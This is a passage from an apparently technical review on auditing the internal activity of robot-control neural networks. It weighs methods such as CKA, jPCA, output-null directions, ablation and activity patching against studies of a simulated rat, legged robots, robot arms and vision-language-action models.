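5. Multiply matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two matrices:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√(Σ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σ Lᵢⱼ²))

The score is 1 if K and L have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose one unit's activity is 1 during running, 0 during standing and −1 during spinning, and another's is 1, −1 and 0 during the same behaviors. The products of matching entries in K and L add up to 1, and each matrix has a Frobenius norm of 2, so CKA is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

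The core matched slow movements better than fast ones, and the policy layers matched fast movements better than the core did. In networks with three policy layers, the layer nearest the core was biased towards slow features and the last layer towards fast ones. Even the last layer did not closely match the forces or the movements.

Merel and colleagues then compared each layer's arrangement of behaviours between pairs of tasks, using only behaviours that both tasks contained. The last policy layer's arrangement was similar in the maze and the two-tap task, and in the corridor and the maze. The core's arrangement varied more. In a two-dimensional map of the activity, the core's states were likewise well separated by task, while the policy layers' states partly overlapped.

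CKA is a weak test of whether two tasks use the same activity. Suppose that in the maze, unit 1 takes the values 1, 0 and −1 for running, standing and spinning, while unit 2 stays silent. In the two-tap task, the two units swap roles. CKA between the tasks is 1, although no unit is active in both, and a readout of running from unit 1 would fail in the second task. CKA also subtracts each unit's mean within each task, which removes any constant shift between tasks, the simplest form a task signal could take.

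Unrelated layers can also have a high score. If each layer has p independent, noisy units and the analysis uses k clusters, the expected CKA is about p/(p + k). With 128 units, that is 0.72 for 50 clusters and 0.93 for ten. Correlations between real units lower these values, but a pair of tasks with few behaviours in common will still tend to score higher by chance. An auditor should compare each score with those obtained after shuffling the clusters in one layer, and test whether a readout fitted in one task works in the other.

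### Sequences, rotations and attempts to intervene

In the two-tap task, units in the core and the policy layers peaked one after another, at times spread evenly across the interval between the taps. During running, the order of the peaks in the last policy layer stayed largely the same across tasks. Part of that agreement may come from the way Merel and colleagues selected strides. They looked through the principal components of the same layer's activity, so they were already choosing moments when the activity looked alike. Selecting strides by foot position would avoid this.

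jPCA found slower rotations in the core than in the policy layers. In the two-tap task, the core's fastest rotation accompanied the approach to a reward, and its next fastest accompanied the change from running to tapping. In the policy layers, the fastest rotation followed the phase of running and the next fastest followed the phase of the two taps. These matches fit a slow plan that directs faster movements. They are correlations, though, and a layer that changes slowly will tend to match events that happen slowly.

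The interventions came closer to testing the claim. Merel and colleagues chose rears and spinning jumps, which two separately trained copies of the agent reliably used to reach the orb. They ranked units by how much their activity changed during these movements, then fixed groups of units at their mean activity. Fixing 64 units, half of the last policy layer, disrupted the spinning jump. Fixing core units left the jump intact, although the rat sometimes missed the orb.

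They also tried to trigger behaviour by replacing units' activity with the average pattern recorded during a chosen movement. In the policy layers, this sometimes made the rat spin during the two-tap task. The method worked more reliably in layers closer to the output, and its effect depended on the rat's posture and current behaviour. Stimulating the core rarely caused spins but sometimes produced dashes like those the rat made when searching the maze.

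The dashes are the most suggestive result, because they look more like a search strategy than a single movement. The silencing results are weaker evidence. Every command passes through the last layer, so fixing half of it would spoil a movement in many networks, whatever the layer carries. The movement could survive damage to the core because the policy layers receive the body signals directly. The tests covered one task and two copies of the agent, and Merel and colleagues report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen units.

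### Other explanations for the division

The design of the rat's network already divided the work, because only the critic's errors trained the core. Because the tasks give rewards at different times and for different things, a core that only predicted reward would also differ between tasks. Recovering this known division was a fair check on the methods. Another check would be to run them on a network without such a division and see whether they still show one. Networks with a single policy layer encoded behaviour more similarly across tasks than networks with more policy layers did.

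Differences in how fast units change could also make the core look task-specific. A unit that drifts over several seconds barely changes during a 200-millisecond stride, so its value mostly reflects when the stride happened. Two strides from separate runs of the same task could then differ as much as strides from different tasks. The difference between separate runs of one task is therefore the baseline that any difference between tasks should exceed.

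Similar activity may simply reflect similar behaviour. In Li and colleagues' mazes, for example, similar routes produced neighbouring loops of activity. In the simulated rat, fast movements were more alike across tasks than slow ones, so a layer that tracked fast movements would look task-invariant and one that tracked slow movements would look task-specific, even if neither carried information about the task. Some pairs of tasks also shared more movements than others, so an average across tasks could be misleading.

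### Crossing tasks with movements

A better design records every movement in every task. Suppose an auditor measures two units while the rat runs and spins, in both the foraging and the two-tap task, and gets these mean activities:

| Movement | Unit A, foraging | Unit A, two-tap | Unit B, foraging | Unit B, two-tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Spinning | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

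Unit A's overall mean is 2.5. Its mean is 1.5 in foraging and 3.5 in the two-tap task, each 1 away from the overall mean, so the task contributes 4 × 1² = 4 to the sum of squared deviations over the four cells. The means for running and spinning are 2 and 3, so movement contributes 4 × 0.5² = 1. These two effects account for the entire sum of 5, so the task explains 80% of the variation and movement 20%.

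Unit B has the same overall mean and the same total. Its mean is 2.5 in both tasks, so the task on its own contributes nothing. Movement again contributes 1. The remaining 4, or 80%, is interaction. Changing from foraging to two-tap raises the unit's activity by 2 during running and lowers it by 2 during spinning. Because the effect of the task depends on the movement, Unit B doesn't carry a separate task signal.

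An auditor who had recorded only running would have seen 1 and 3 for both units and called both task-specific. CKA between the tasks would not have distinguished the units either, because it equals 1 for both. It ignores constant shifts and sign reversals, and with only two movements it can't take any other value.

For a whole layer, the auditor adds up the task, movement and interaction sums over all units and calculates the shares from these totals. In a two-by-two design, each of the three shares would average about a third if the cell means contained only noise, so a task share of 30% would mean little. The auditor can estimate how much noise contributes by repeating the calculation after shuffling the task labels between whole runs. An untrained copy of the network gives a second baseline.

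A separation found this way is convincing only if the movements match across tasks. Running in a maze includes more turns than running along a corridor, so the label "running" is too coarse. The auditor should define movements using only data about the body, then pair moments from different tasks that match in posture, speed and phase of the stride, and drop moments without a match. If few moments remain, the tasks may share too little movement to test whether the plan is separate from the control of movement.

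A simulator allows a closer match, because the auditor can save the state of the rat and its network mid-stride, then continue from it once in the corridor and once in the maze. For the next few steps the body's posture is nearly the same in both runs, so a difference in network activity comes from the new scenery. Changing the scenery without changing the task, for example by recolouring the corridor walls, shows how much of that difference is only a response to a new image.

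The crossed design also suggests testing whether readouts transfer. The auditor fits a readout of the task during running and tests it during spinning, then fits a readout of the stride's phase in foraging and tests it in the two-tap task. If the plan is separate and the controller is reusable, both readouts should transfer.

### A crossed design in monkeys

Neuroscientists have used this kind of design to compare motor cortex with the supplementary motor area, a neighbouring region that many of them associate with sequences and self-initiated movements. In *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex*, Lara, Cunningham and Churchland (2018) had two monkeys reach in eight directions, either after a go cue, at a moment of their own choosing, or to catch a moving target. The hand followed similar paths in all three conditions, though it moved slightly faster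 towards moving targets.

The two areas looked alike by standard measures. Neurons in both changed their activity before and during movement, and the strength of their directional preferences rose and fell together across the two areas, with correlations of at least 0.92. Lara and colleagues then searched each area for four directions in which a linear rule described the activity well, without requiring that rule to be a rotation. The table gives the results for the two monkeys.

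| Measure | Supplementary motor area | Motor cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the linear rule | 0.22 and 0.52 | 0.84 and 0.76 |
| Fit of the rule's rotational part | 0.11 and 0.23 | 0.74 and 0.62 |
| Speed of the best-fitting rotations, turns per second | Below 1.1 | About 1.5 to 3 |
| Effect of the rules for starting | Much larger than in motor cortex | 2–3% of the variance |

The reaches were so similar that differences in movement are unlikely to explain the effect of the rules in the supplementary motor area. This is better evidence for a separation than the comparison of the rat's layers. It doesn't show what the area tracks, though, because the three conditions also differed in the colour of the target, the visual cues and the rewards. Lara and colleagues also didn't intervene to test whether the signal affects the movement.

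When a movement starts, activity in motor cortex shifts in a way that is similar across movements. Lara and colleagues also found this shift in the supplementary motor area, where it is nearly the same under every rule. An auditor who sorts all activity into task-related and movement-related could overlook such a trigger, because it doesn't change with the task or the movement.

### Directions that leave the output unchanged

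A plan and a controller can share the same units, without needing separate areas or layers, if the network uses different combinations of those units for each. Suppose a muscle command is the sum of two units' activities. If one unit rises by 3 and the other falls by 3, the command stays the same, so the combination (1, −1) is an output-null direction, meaning that activity can change along it without affecting the output. If both units rise by 3, the command rises by 6, so (1, 1) is an output-potent direction.

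For many units, the output is y = Wx, where x is the population state and W holds the readout weights. A direction n is output-null if Wn = 0. A singular value decomposition of W separates these directions from those that affect the output. *Constraints on neural redundancy* analyses cursor experiments in which a known matrix turned ten dimensions of a monkey's neural activity into the two components of the cursor's velocity, leaving eight output-null dimensions.

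Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014), in *Cortical activity in the null space*, used this idea to explain how motor cortex can be active before a reach without moving the arm. They estimated W by regressing muscle activity on neural activity during movement, then applied it to neural activity recorded while the monkey held still. The changes in neural activity largely cancelled out. They found a similar effect between premotor and motor cortex, which may explain why preparatory activity is weaker in motor cortex.

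In a commentary on *Cortical activity in the null space*, Lebedev (2017) raises two objections. First, regression weights show correlation and need not correspond to connections between neurons and muscles. Second, Kaufman's monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen while they waited, so the apparent null directions could reflect gaze and attention. In earlier experiments without this restriction, the population's summed preferred directions pointed towards the coming movement while the animals were still waiting. *A vector calculus for neural computation in the cerebellum* likewise points out that researchers infer each neuron's weights from a model that relates activity to movement.

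The objection about weights largely doesn't apply to an artificial policy, because the auditor can read W from the network. If a linear readout turns the 128 units of the rat's last layer into 38 commands, at least 90 dimensions are output-null. Activity spread evenly over all directions would have about 70% of its variance in those dimensions, so finding 70% during preparation is not evidence of a separate plan. The auditor should compare the share before movement with the share during movement, and with the share in random sets of 90 directions.

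If the readout is nonlinear, the directions in which activity affects the output depend on the current state. The auditor can find them from the Jacobian of the output with respect to the units' activity, but they hold only for small changes in that activity. They also depend on which output the auditor chooses. Activity that has no effect on the joint commands may still affect another layer, or the same layer one step later.

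This method separates preparation from execution in time. *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog* reported that a trained robot arm's recurrent network also moved between distinct preparatory and execution states. But preparatory activity isn't necessarily a task-specific plan. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* showed that a reach in a given direction had a similar preparatory state under all three sets of rules. An auditor therefore also needs the crossed design to call output-null activity a plan for the task, and even then the plan may not reveal the agent's goal.

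### When a network has reason to prepare

A network can produce the same reach with or without preparation, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a good controller prepares. Schimel, Kao and Hennequin (2024), in *When and why does motor preparation arise in recurrent neural network models*, studied when preparation helps. They built recurrent networks of 200 units that drove a simulated two-joint arm. They calculated the inputs that would best steer each network, without training its connections for the task, and let those inputs arrive before or after the go cue.

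The calculation penalised distance from the target, movement before the cue and the size of the inputs. The inputs that minimised these penalties began before the cue, even though nothing required them to. Schimel and colleagues measured this with a preparation index, the total squared input during the delay divided by the total during the rest of the trial. The index rose with longer delays and levelled off at about 1.3 for delays over 300 milliseconds. Preparation let the arm reach the target sooner with weaker inputs.

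A network with two units shows why. One unit, the source, drives the other, the sink, and only one of them moves the hand. When the sink moves the hand, an early input can raise the source's activity without causing movement, and the source then drives the sink. The preparation index in this case was about 0.54. When the source moves the hand, an early input can avoid causing movement only by acting on the sink, which has no effect on the source. In this case the index was about zero.

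Schimel and colleagues turned this into two numbers that an auditor can calculate. For a linear network dx/dt = Ax with output Cx, they solve

AᵀQ + QA + CᵀC = 0

For any starting state n, nᵀQn is the total squared output that follows. Its average over output-null directions, α, measures how strongly activity that produces no immediate output affects later output. In the two-unit example, w is the strength of the connection from source to sink, and time is in units of the network's time constant. If the source starts at 1, its activity decays as e^(−t) and the sink's activity is wt·e^(−t). The integral of the sink's squared activity is w²/4, so α is w²/4 if the sink moves the hand and zero if the source does.

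The other number, β, measures how easily inputs can steer the output directly. It comes from

AP + PAᵀ + I = 0

where P describes how activity spreads after random inputs, and β is its average variance along the output directions. Preparation is most useful when α is high and β is low. A weighted combination of the two explained 93% of the variance in the preparation index across networks of the main type, compared with 35% for α alone and 30% for β alone. The same weights explained 69% across other types of network.

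An auditor can apply this to a recurrent policy near a stable fixed point. Because the policy runs in discrete steps, the equation for Q becomes Q = JᵀQJ + CᵀC, where J is the network's Jacobian. A low α suggests that preparation would help the network little, so the absence of preparatory activity would be unsurprising.

The prediction depends on the assumed penalties. *When preparation pays off* (Churchland, 2024) defends a limit on the inputs to motor cortex on the grounds that motor cortex would be unnecessary if those inputs could do anything. Many robot policies have no such penalty on signals between their layers, and may benefit less from preparing. Schimel and colleagues also assumed that the length of the delay was known in advance. In pilot simulations with unpredictable delays, preparation still appeared, but its timing depended on how the controller handled the uncertainty.

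### Changes of mode within one task

Activity can also separate into distinct patterns when the task stays the same. In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained 14 agents by reinforcement learning to find the source of a simulated odour, then analysed the best five. Each agent used a recurrent network of 64 units, sensed only the local wind and odour concentration, and chose how far to move and turn.

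The agents behaved in three ways, depending mainly on how long ago they had last smelled the odour. While tracking, they smelled it at intervals of less than half a second and moved quickly towards its source. After losing it for about half a second, they made large movements, usually across the wind, to recover it. After more than about a second without it, they spiralled or swung from side to side.

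The network's activity formed a funnel-like structure in the tracking mode and something close to a limit cycle when the agent was lost. Activity in the recovering mode fell in a less definite region between the two. Singh and colleagues saw this arrangement in four of the five agents and found no fixed points in any. Five to eight principal components captured 90% of the variance. The activity also reflected the agent's heading and the time since it last encountered the odour.

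An auditor who compared a steady plume with a patchy one could mistake these modes for a task signal. The agent would be lost more often in the patchy plume, so its average activity would differ even if the network used the same rules in both. Comparing moments equally long after the last odour would reduce this problem.

The modes may be less distinct than they look. Singh and colleagues chose the boundaries between them by eye, using a variable that the network also tracks, so some of the separation in the activity follows from the definition. The repeating wind signals that an agent receives while flying in spirals could also produce the loop. Comparing the same movements across modes would help here too, for example left turns of the same speed during tracking and while lost.

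### Networks without a built-in division

Later work casts doubt on whether training alone tends to produce the division found in the simulated rat. *Learning Options for Compositional Motor Control with Adapter Banks* (Kumar, Mattar and Duncker, 2026) compared two controllers for a simulated arm with six muscles. One was a single recurrent network given a label for the current task. The other had a shared recurrent core and ten adapters, small networks that modify the core's activity, with one adapter active at a time except during brief transitions. The tasks occupied nearly the same dimensions in the single network but were spread across different ones in the version with adapters.

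Kumar and colleagues tested all 25 combinations of five adapters for the outward movement and five for the return. A different outward adapter had been selected for each task, and forcing another one made the error substantially larger. For the return movement, straight reaches and clockwise circles shared one adapter, and the other three tasks shared another.

This shows that the design can be used to test whether tasks occupy separate dimensions. It doesn't test whether the network separates tasks from movements, because each task was defined by its movement (a straight reach, a circle or a figure of eight). An adapter for the circle task might encode a plan for the task or just produce the circular movement. A crossed version of the experiment could have the arm draw the same circle in different tasks, such as following a moving target or avoiding an obstacle.

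*Arnold* (An, Chiappa and colleagues, 2025) trained a single transformer on 14 tasks, including reaching, handling objects and walking, with four simulated human body models. The network has no separate planning module. The study looked for muscle synergies, groups of muscles that the network activates together, and limited the muscle commands to selected synergies to see which ones each task needed. The important synergies remained largely specific to each task.

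This is nearly the opposite of the result from the simulated rat, where activity close to the output was the most similar across tasks. But the studies measured different things. An and colleagues examined the commands, and turning a die may need different commands from reorienting a pen regardless of the activity inside the network. They suggest that shared strategies may exist further upstream. They also found that the usual method, which keeps the combinations with the most variance, underestimated how many dimensions the tasks needed.

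The division between planning and control is easier to see in vision-language-action models, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Many combine a vision-language model with a separate part, the action expert, that produces the movements. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models and found that, in those with both parts, the vision-language model chose the goal and the action expert generated the movement. As with the simulated rat, the designers had built in this division before training.

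The layers that carry task information differ between these models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) changed the instructions given to two models and traced the effect on their actions. In GR00T N1.7, the sensitive layers were mainly early ones that read from the vision-language model. In π0.5, they included the earliest layers and some later ones. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that task information had to pass through the final block in VLA-Adapter, while other designs spread it over many layers. An auditor therefore can't assume that early layers hold the plan and late layers only control movement.

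These models are well suited to a crossed test because an auditor can change the task by changing a sentence. The auditor might tell a robot to "put the cup on the plate" in one trial and "put the cup in the sink" in another, with the cup, plate and sink in the same places. Both tasks start with a reach for the cup. If the paths match until the robot grasps the cup, activity that differs during the reach reflects the instruction or the movement still to come. Repeating the trials with each instruction reworded would show whether the activity depends on the task or only on the wording.

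## Testing the account by changing the network's activity

Activity that reflects an instruction may still have no effect on what the robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four policies that take camera images and written instructions. Training had paired each simulated tabletop scene with one object, and the researchers asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The policies went for the object from training in 86.5 to 98.3% of trials and for the requested one in 0.5 to 13%. Yet linear readouts of the policies' activity identified the requested object with high accuracy.

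The policies did respond to language. On one set of tasks, replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success rate from 98% to 11.7%. But the activity that identified the requested object rarely determined which object the robot picked up.

A readout can use whatever weights best recover the object, but training has fixed the weights that the policy's next layer uses. Suppose a policy's output is 0.01 times the activity of one unit plus the activity of another. The units vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The first unit accounts for 99% of the variance in activity but only about 1% of the variance in the output, because it contributes just 0.01² × 100 = 0.01 to the latter. A plot of the leading principal component would therefore show activity that has almost no effect on the output.

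A pattern in the network's activity may be a by-product of the movement, or one of two patterns that can each produce the same action. Recordings alone can't show which is true, so the auditor has to change the activity and watch how the robot's movement changes.

### Nudging the state along or across its path

The gentlest intervention adds a small vector to the population state at one time step and then lets the network and robot continue. If the activity follows a limit cycle, the result should depend on the vector's direction. Suppose the state travels around a circle of radius 1 twice a second, and the auditor adds a vector of length 0.2 that points along the path. The state jumps ahead by 0.197 radians, which normally takes 16 milliseconds. If nothing outside the system sets its timing, all later activity should arrive 16 milliseconds early. The same vector pointed outwards should leave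 no lasting change, as long as the state turns equally fast at a larger radius.

Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, changed the network's activity while a simulated ANYmal robot walked at 2 metres per second. They nudged the recurrent layer's 256 values along the first principal component. When that direction lay along the path of the network's state, the nudge caused a lasting shift in timing, visible in the first four components. When it pointed across the path, the state returned to its usual loop. A nudge along the fourth component had no visible effect on any of the four.

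These results are consistent with a limit cycle of the robot and network together, and suggest that activity in the leading plane can move both along that cycle. They don't show that the network generates the rhythm by itself, because a nudge also changes the torques, which can make a leg land early and so change the feedback. To separate the network's effect from the feedback's, an auditor could repeat the nudge while sending the robot the torques from an undisturbed run. The feedback would then keep its original timing, so any shift that persisted would have to come from the network.

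Rush and colleagues ran one trial of each kind, and a full test needs two controls. The first is a set of random nudges of the same length, applied at the same moments. The second is a check that the nudged state is one the network normally visits, since a reaction to a strange state reveals little about ordinary walking. The auditor can measure the distance from the nudged state to the nearest state in other, undisturbed trials, and compare it with the same distance for states without a nudge. Alternatively, the auditor can swap in the state recorded 20 milliseconds later in a different stride, which also moves the network along its path, but to a state it has visited.

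### Silencing units

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on certain units, and the result can depend on how the auditor silences them. Suppose a unit's activity stays between 0.75 and 0.85. Setting it to zero removes a steady input that later units received throughout training, and the robot may fall for that reason alone. Fixing it at 0.8 removes only the variation. Rush and colleagues fixed each silenced unit at its average over an undisturbed stride. Fixing every unit this way can still create an unusual state, because it puts the network's activity at the centre of its loop, a state that never occurs during walking.

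Some experiments separate a unit's direct effect on the output from its effect through other units. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) set one unit's output to the other recurrent units to zero but kept its connection to the output layer, then measured how far the network's most likely stopping point moved along a track. Any movement had to come from the unit's effect on the rest of the network.

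*Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (2026) describes two further tests. The first resets the network's state to zero before every step, which removes its memory. The second changes one part of the input or state at each of 252 recorded moments and computes the next action without sending it to the robot. The second test isolates the immediate effect of a change but misses small changes that build up over a stride.

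Rush and colleagues combined silencing with a sideways push of 3.5 times the robot's weight, lasting 80 milliseconds. They had trained the controller on rough terrain, with random pushes of at most 0.24 times the robot's weight in each direction. When the push came just as the left front and right hind feet touched down, the robot with an intact controller recovered in nearly every trial by swinging its right hind leg far out. Averaged over all moments of the stride, it recovered in 54% of trials. Comparing silenced and intact controllers is therefore fair only if both are pushed at the same point in the stride.

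To find the units behind the leg swing, they gave each unit the score

h · ∂τ/∂h

where h is the unit's activity and τ is the torque at the right hind hip. The score estimates how much the unit contributes to the torque at that moment. In the recurrent layer's output, four units had scores that differed most from those of a normal stride. Silencing these four lowered recovery from 100% to 42%, which supports the claim that recovery from this push depends on them. Silencing larger sets of high-scoring units in this output also did more damage than silencing random sets of the same size.

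The same ranking failed for the hidden state that the recurrent layer receives from the previous step. Silencing high-scoring units there did less damage than silencing random ones. Rush and colleagues point out that these scores were all low. The score also covers only one torque at one instant, whereas a memory may matter because it affects later steps or the other legs.

They therefore searched by random sampling. In each of 400 parallel trials, they silenced eight random units, then eight more, until they had silenced all 128. For each unit, they compared the recovery rate in trials that silenced it with the rate in trials that did not. This comparison identified seven of the LSTM's memory cells. Silencing those seven together lowered recovery from 100% to 3%, while silencing random sets of cells lowered it by a comparable amount only when the sets included nearly all 128. The gradient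 scores had identified only two of the seven.

Sampling needs a second test because the first round silences each unit in only about 25 of the 400 trials. If the true recovery rate is 80%, the standard error of each unit's estimate is 8 percentage points, so a few of the 128 units will look important by chance. Rush and colleagues guard against this by testing the seven cells separately. That test is good evidence that the robot's memory contributes to recovery, though only for one controller and one kind of push.

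Recovery also depends on feedback. Holding the sideways speed reading constant lowered the recovery rate to 0%, and holding the roll rate reading constant lowered it to 12%. Holding the yaw rate reading constant had no effect.

The robot still walked, at 1.6 metres per second, when every recurrent unit was silenced. This was the most surprising result, because from recordings alone the recurrent layer's clean loop looks like the generator of the gait. Sensory signals that pass straight through the layer are enough for walking, though the loop may still set the timing of normal walking, as the nudges suggest.

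This result also makes it less likely that silencing the seven cells simply stopped the robot from walking. It doesn't rule that out, because silencing part of the memory can produce misleading signals that silencing all of it does not. The direct check is to silence only those seven cells and test whether the robot can still walk when undisturbed.

Finding no effect is weaker evidence than finding one. If either of two units can trigger the leg swing, silencing them one at a time changes nothing, so the auditor should also silence them together. Random comparison sets should match the chosen units in number, variance and output connection strength, because very active units tend to affect behavior more, whatever information they carry.

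### A robot arm with conspicuous rotations

In *Decoding Neural Population Dynamics through Robotic Analog*, Chen, Tao and colleagues also tested whether rotations in the activity of the recurrent layer in their robot arm's network contribute to movement. These rotations distinguish the layer's activity from surrogate data. The arm bends when electric current heats and shortens its 12 artificial muscles. The network learned to set the currents in simulation, then brought the physical arm to within 5 millimetres of its targets on average.

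Preparation and execution used partly separate activity. Chen and colleagues treated the first 1.2 seconds as preparation and found that more than half of the variance in each period lay outside the other period's main dimensions. The leading components of the two periods were also nearly at right angles, but this is weak evidence because two random directions in the 30-dimensional space they used are typically about 82 degrees apart.

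To see what the rotations do, the researchers held the recurrent layer at the pattern of the first jPCA axis for 60 steps and let the output layer drive the muscles. The arm moved at close to 90 degrees to the reach, so they propose that the rotations make sideways corrections. But a rotating state never stays on one axis, and the held state contained no activity outside that axis. Random directions in three-dimensional space also average 90 degrees from any given reach, with a typical deviation of 33 degrees, so the measured angles support the proposal only if they cluster more tightly around 90 degrees. Holding the layer at random patterns of the same size would provide the missing control.

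The next analysis compared how well different directions of activity predict the target signal, which is the distance and direction still to go. The output-potent directions explained 80 to 90% of this signal, and the rotational directions explained less than 15%. The comparison favours the output-potent directions because Chen and colleagues chose them by fitting activity to the target signal, while jPCA, which finds the rotational directions, ignores the target. For the same reason, the output-potent directions may not be the ones that drive the muscles.

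They then ranked the units by their part in the rotation. Each unit's score is

√(v₁² + v₂²) · C

where v₁ and v₂ are its weights on the two rotation axes, and C measures how closely its activity follows the rotation's angle. Cutting the connections of the highest-scoring units, without retraining, increased the reaching error more than cutting those of random units. The paper's results describe cutting only output connections, while its methods describe cutting input connections too.

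The rotations are the most visible pattern in this arm's network activity. They occur in directions that contain little information about the target, but they involve units that the arm needs for accurate reaching. An auditor therefore cannot reliably judge a pattern's effect on behaviour from its prominence or from the information it contains.

Pruning units is also different from removing a rotation. A unit that takes part in the rotation is active in other directions too, and cutting its connections removes everything it carries. A closer test keeps every unit and removes only the activity in the rotation's plane:

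h_new = h − VVᵀ(h − m)

Here h is the recurrent state, m is its average, and the two columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the plane. The auditor can send h_new only to the output layer, or only to the recurrent layer's next step, and compare the results with those for random planes that contain as much variance. If reaching gets worse only when h_new goes to the recurrent layer, the rotation matters through the network's later activity and not as a direct command. A result from the arm hints at such an indirect role. Removing the leading modes of a linear model of its dynamics made performance much worse, although those modes were not strongly aligned with the output-potent directions.

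### Replacing activity with that of another condition

An auditor can replace activity with activity recorded in another condition instead of removing it. Each replaced part then stays within its normal range, although its combination with the rest of the network's activity may be new. Replacement also allows a more specific prediction than removal does. If the replaced activity encodes the goal, the robot should pursue the other condition's goal.

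Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of vision-language-action models doing one task and injected it at every step while the models attempted another. When they replaced the activity in two layers of π0.5's action expert this way, the robot's actions followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. Random vectors of the same size did no better than chance.

The same injection on a physical arm produced the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. Without injection, the arm did not perform the task in any trial. When the experimenters moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the injection still sent the arm to the old position in all 50 trials. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activity encodes a movement to fixed coordinates rather than the idea of picking up an object.

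That conclusion is safe for the injected layers, but they are only the last two of 18. Replacing the activity of both at every step is close to replaying the recorded commands, which would produce a reach to the old position whatever was there. Without injection, the same policy reached for the moved object, so the policy as a whole uses the object's position.

The success rate also depends on how success is measured. In GR00T N1.5, the injected task prevailed in 57% of cases when judged by action similarity, but in only 6.7% when judged by hand velocity.

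The edits to the vision-language part are better evidence about goals. When there was no written instruction, changing the activity at the positions where it would normally appear restored the choice of goal in four of five models. Random edits and edits for the wrong task did not restore it.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) separates the choice of object from the place the arm reaches for. Its scenes contain two objects, such as an apple on the left and a banana on the right. The experimenters copied activity from one run (the donor) into another (the recipient). The table shows how this should affect the recipient's reach, depending on what the copied activity encodes.

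| Difference between the two runs | It carries the requested object | It carries the layout | It carries the target's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both the request and the layout, so the target stays in the same place | Reach changes | Reach changes | Reach stays |
| Only the request | Reach changes | Reach stays | Reach changes |
| Only the layout | Reach stays | Reach changes | Reach changes |

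The effect of a patch is

E = ⟨p − o, r − o⟩ / |r − o|²

where o is the original path, p is the path after the patch, and r is the path when the instruction names the other object. E is 0 if the patch has no effect in that direction and 1 if it moves the reach all the way to the other object.

In the MolmoBot model, the action expert reads from all 36 layers of the vision-language part. Replacing what it read from layer 24 moved the reach more than halfway when the target's location differed. When only the location stayed the same, the absolute value of E was at most 0.022 in all three models tested. The expert therefore seems to receive the location of an object that has already been chosen. Patches to early layers changed the reach through the object's name or the scene's layout, so the model appears to combine the two in later layers.

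A second experiment tested this on complete tasks. A version of MolmoBot trained with only three of the 36 connections succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 episodes, compared with 46.9% for the original. After equal amounts of extra training, a version that kept only layer 24 succeeded in 44.5%, and one that kept only layer 12 succeeded in 17.8%. These connections are enough for a policy of this kind, though the original may also use others. The patches covered only the first moment of each episode and 13 pairs of objects in two positions.

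### When causal importance and geometry come apart

Many population methods describe the geometry of activity, or which states are close together and which are far apart. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared geometry with causal effects in two models. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest estimated effects on the predicted actions. Yet CKA, a measure of geometric similarity, hardly changed between the normal and altered activity. A small shift can matter if later layers amplify it, as in the example with two units. In π0.5, the difference between geometry and causal effects was not clear.

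Those effects were estimates from attribution patching, a shortcut that avoids rerunning the model for every layer:

estimated effect ≈ (a_clean − a_altered) · ∇M

Here a is a layer's activity under the normal or altered instruction, and ∇M is the gradient of the prediction error with respect to that activity. The estimates correlated with the effects of replacing the activity at 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. As with the legged robot, gradients were useful for finding candidates in one case but misleading in another, so an auditor should confirm any candidate by changing the activity itself.

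Silencing features in sparse autoencoders calls for similar caution. These networks represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a clear meaning. Grant and colleagues found that silencing a single feature had no effect in 28 to 92% of the concept-task combinations they tested, probably because several features carry the same concept.

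Replacing the network's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction can itself break the policy. One autoencoder, trained on activity averaged over the planned actions, reproduced more than 95% of the variance in π0.5's activity, but putting its output back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%. Before silencing any feature, the auditor should therefore insert the unaltered reconstruction and check that the robot can still do its tasks.

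Activity that predicts success need not cause it either. In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers to distinguish π0.5's activity in successful and failed attempts, then shifted the activity along the classifiers' directions. Average success on 15 tasks rose from 44.4% to 66.2%, compared with 44% for a random direction. But they had to determine by trial whether to add or subtract each direction, and in six of the tasks the sign they chose pushed the activity towards what the classifier had labelled failure. In one of those six, putting milk in a basket, success rose from 19.3% to 72.7%.

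The directions clearly affect behaviour, but the classifier's labels don't explain how. Lei and colleagues tuned the strength for each task, so a strict control would tune the sign and strength of random directions in the same way.

### What population dynamics adds

None of these experiments on vision-language-action models required jPCA, tangling or fixed points. Replacing activity in one run with activity from a matched run is a more direct way to find where a policy turns an instruction into a target, and it can distinguish between claims that a plot of rotations cannot.

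Population dynamics is most useful for predicting what happens after an intervention. A patch at the first moment of a reach reveals little about the grasp two seconds later, and the legged robot's response to a push depended heavily on when in its stride the push came. A dynamical account predicts which disturbances will fade, which will persist, and when the network will be most sensitive. It also directs the auditor to patterns shared by many units, which silencing one unit or feature at a time can miss. The benefit is smaller for a model that computes each group of actions from scratch using new images, because any lasting effect has to pass through the robot and its surroundings.

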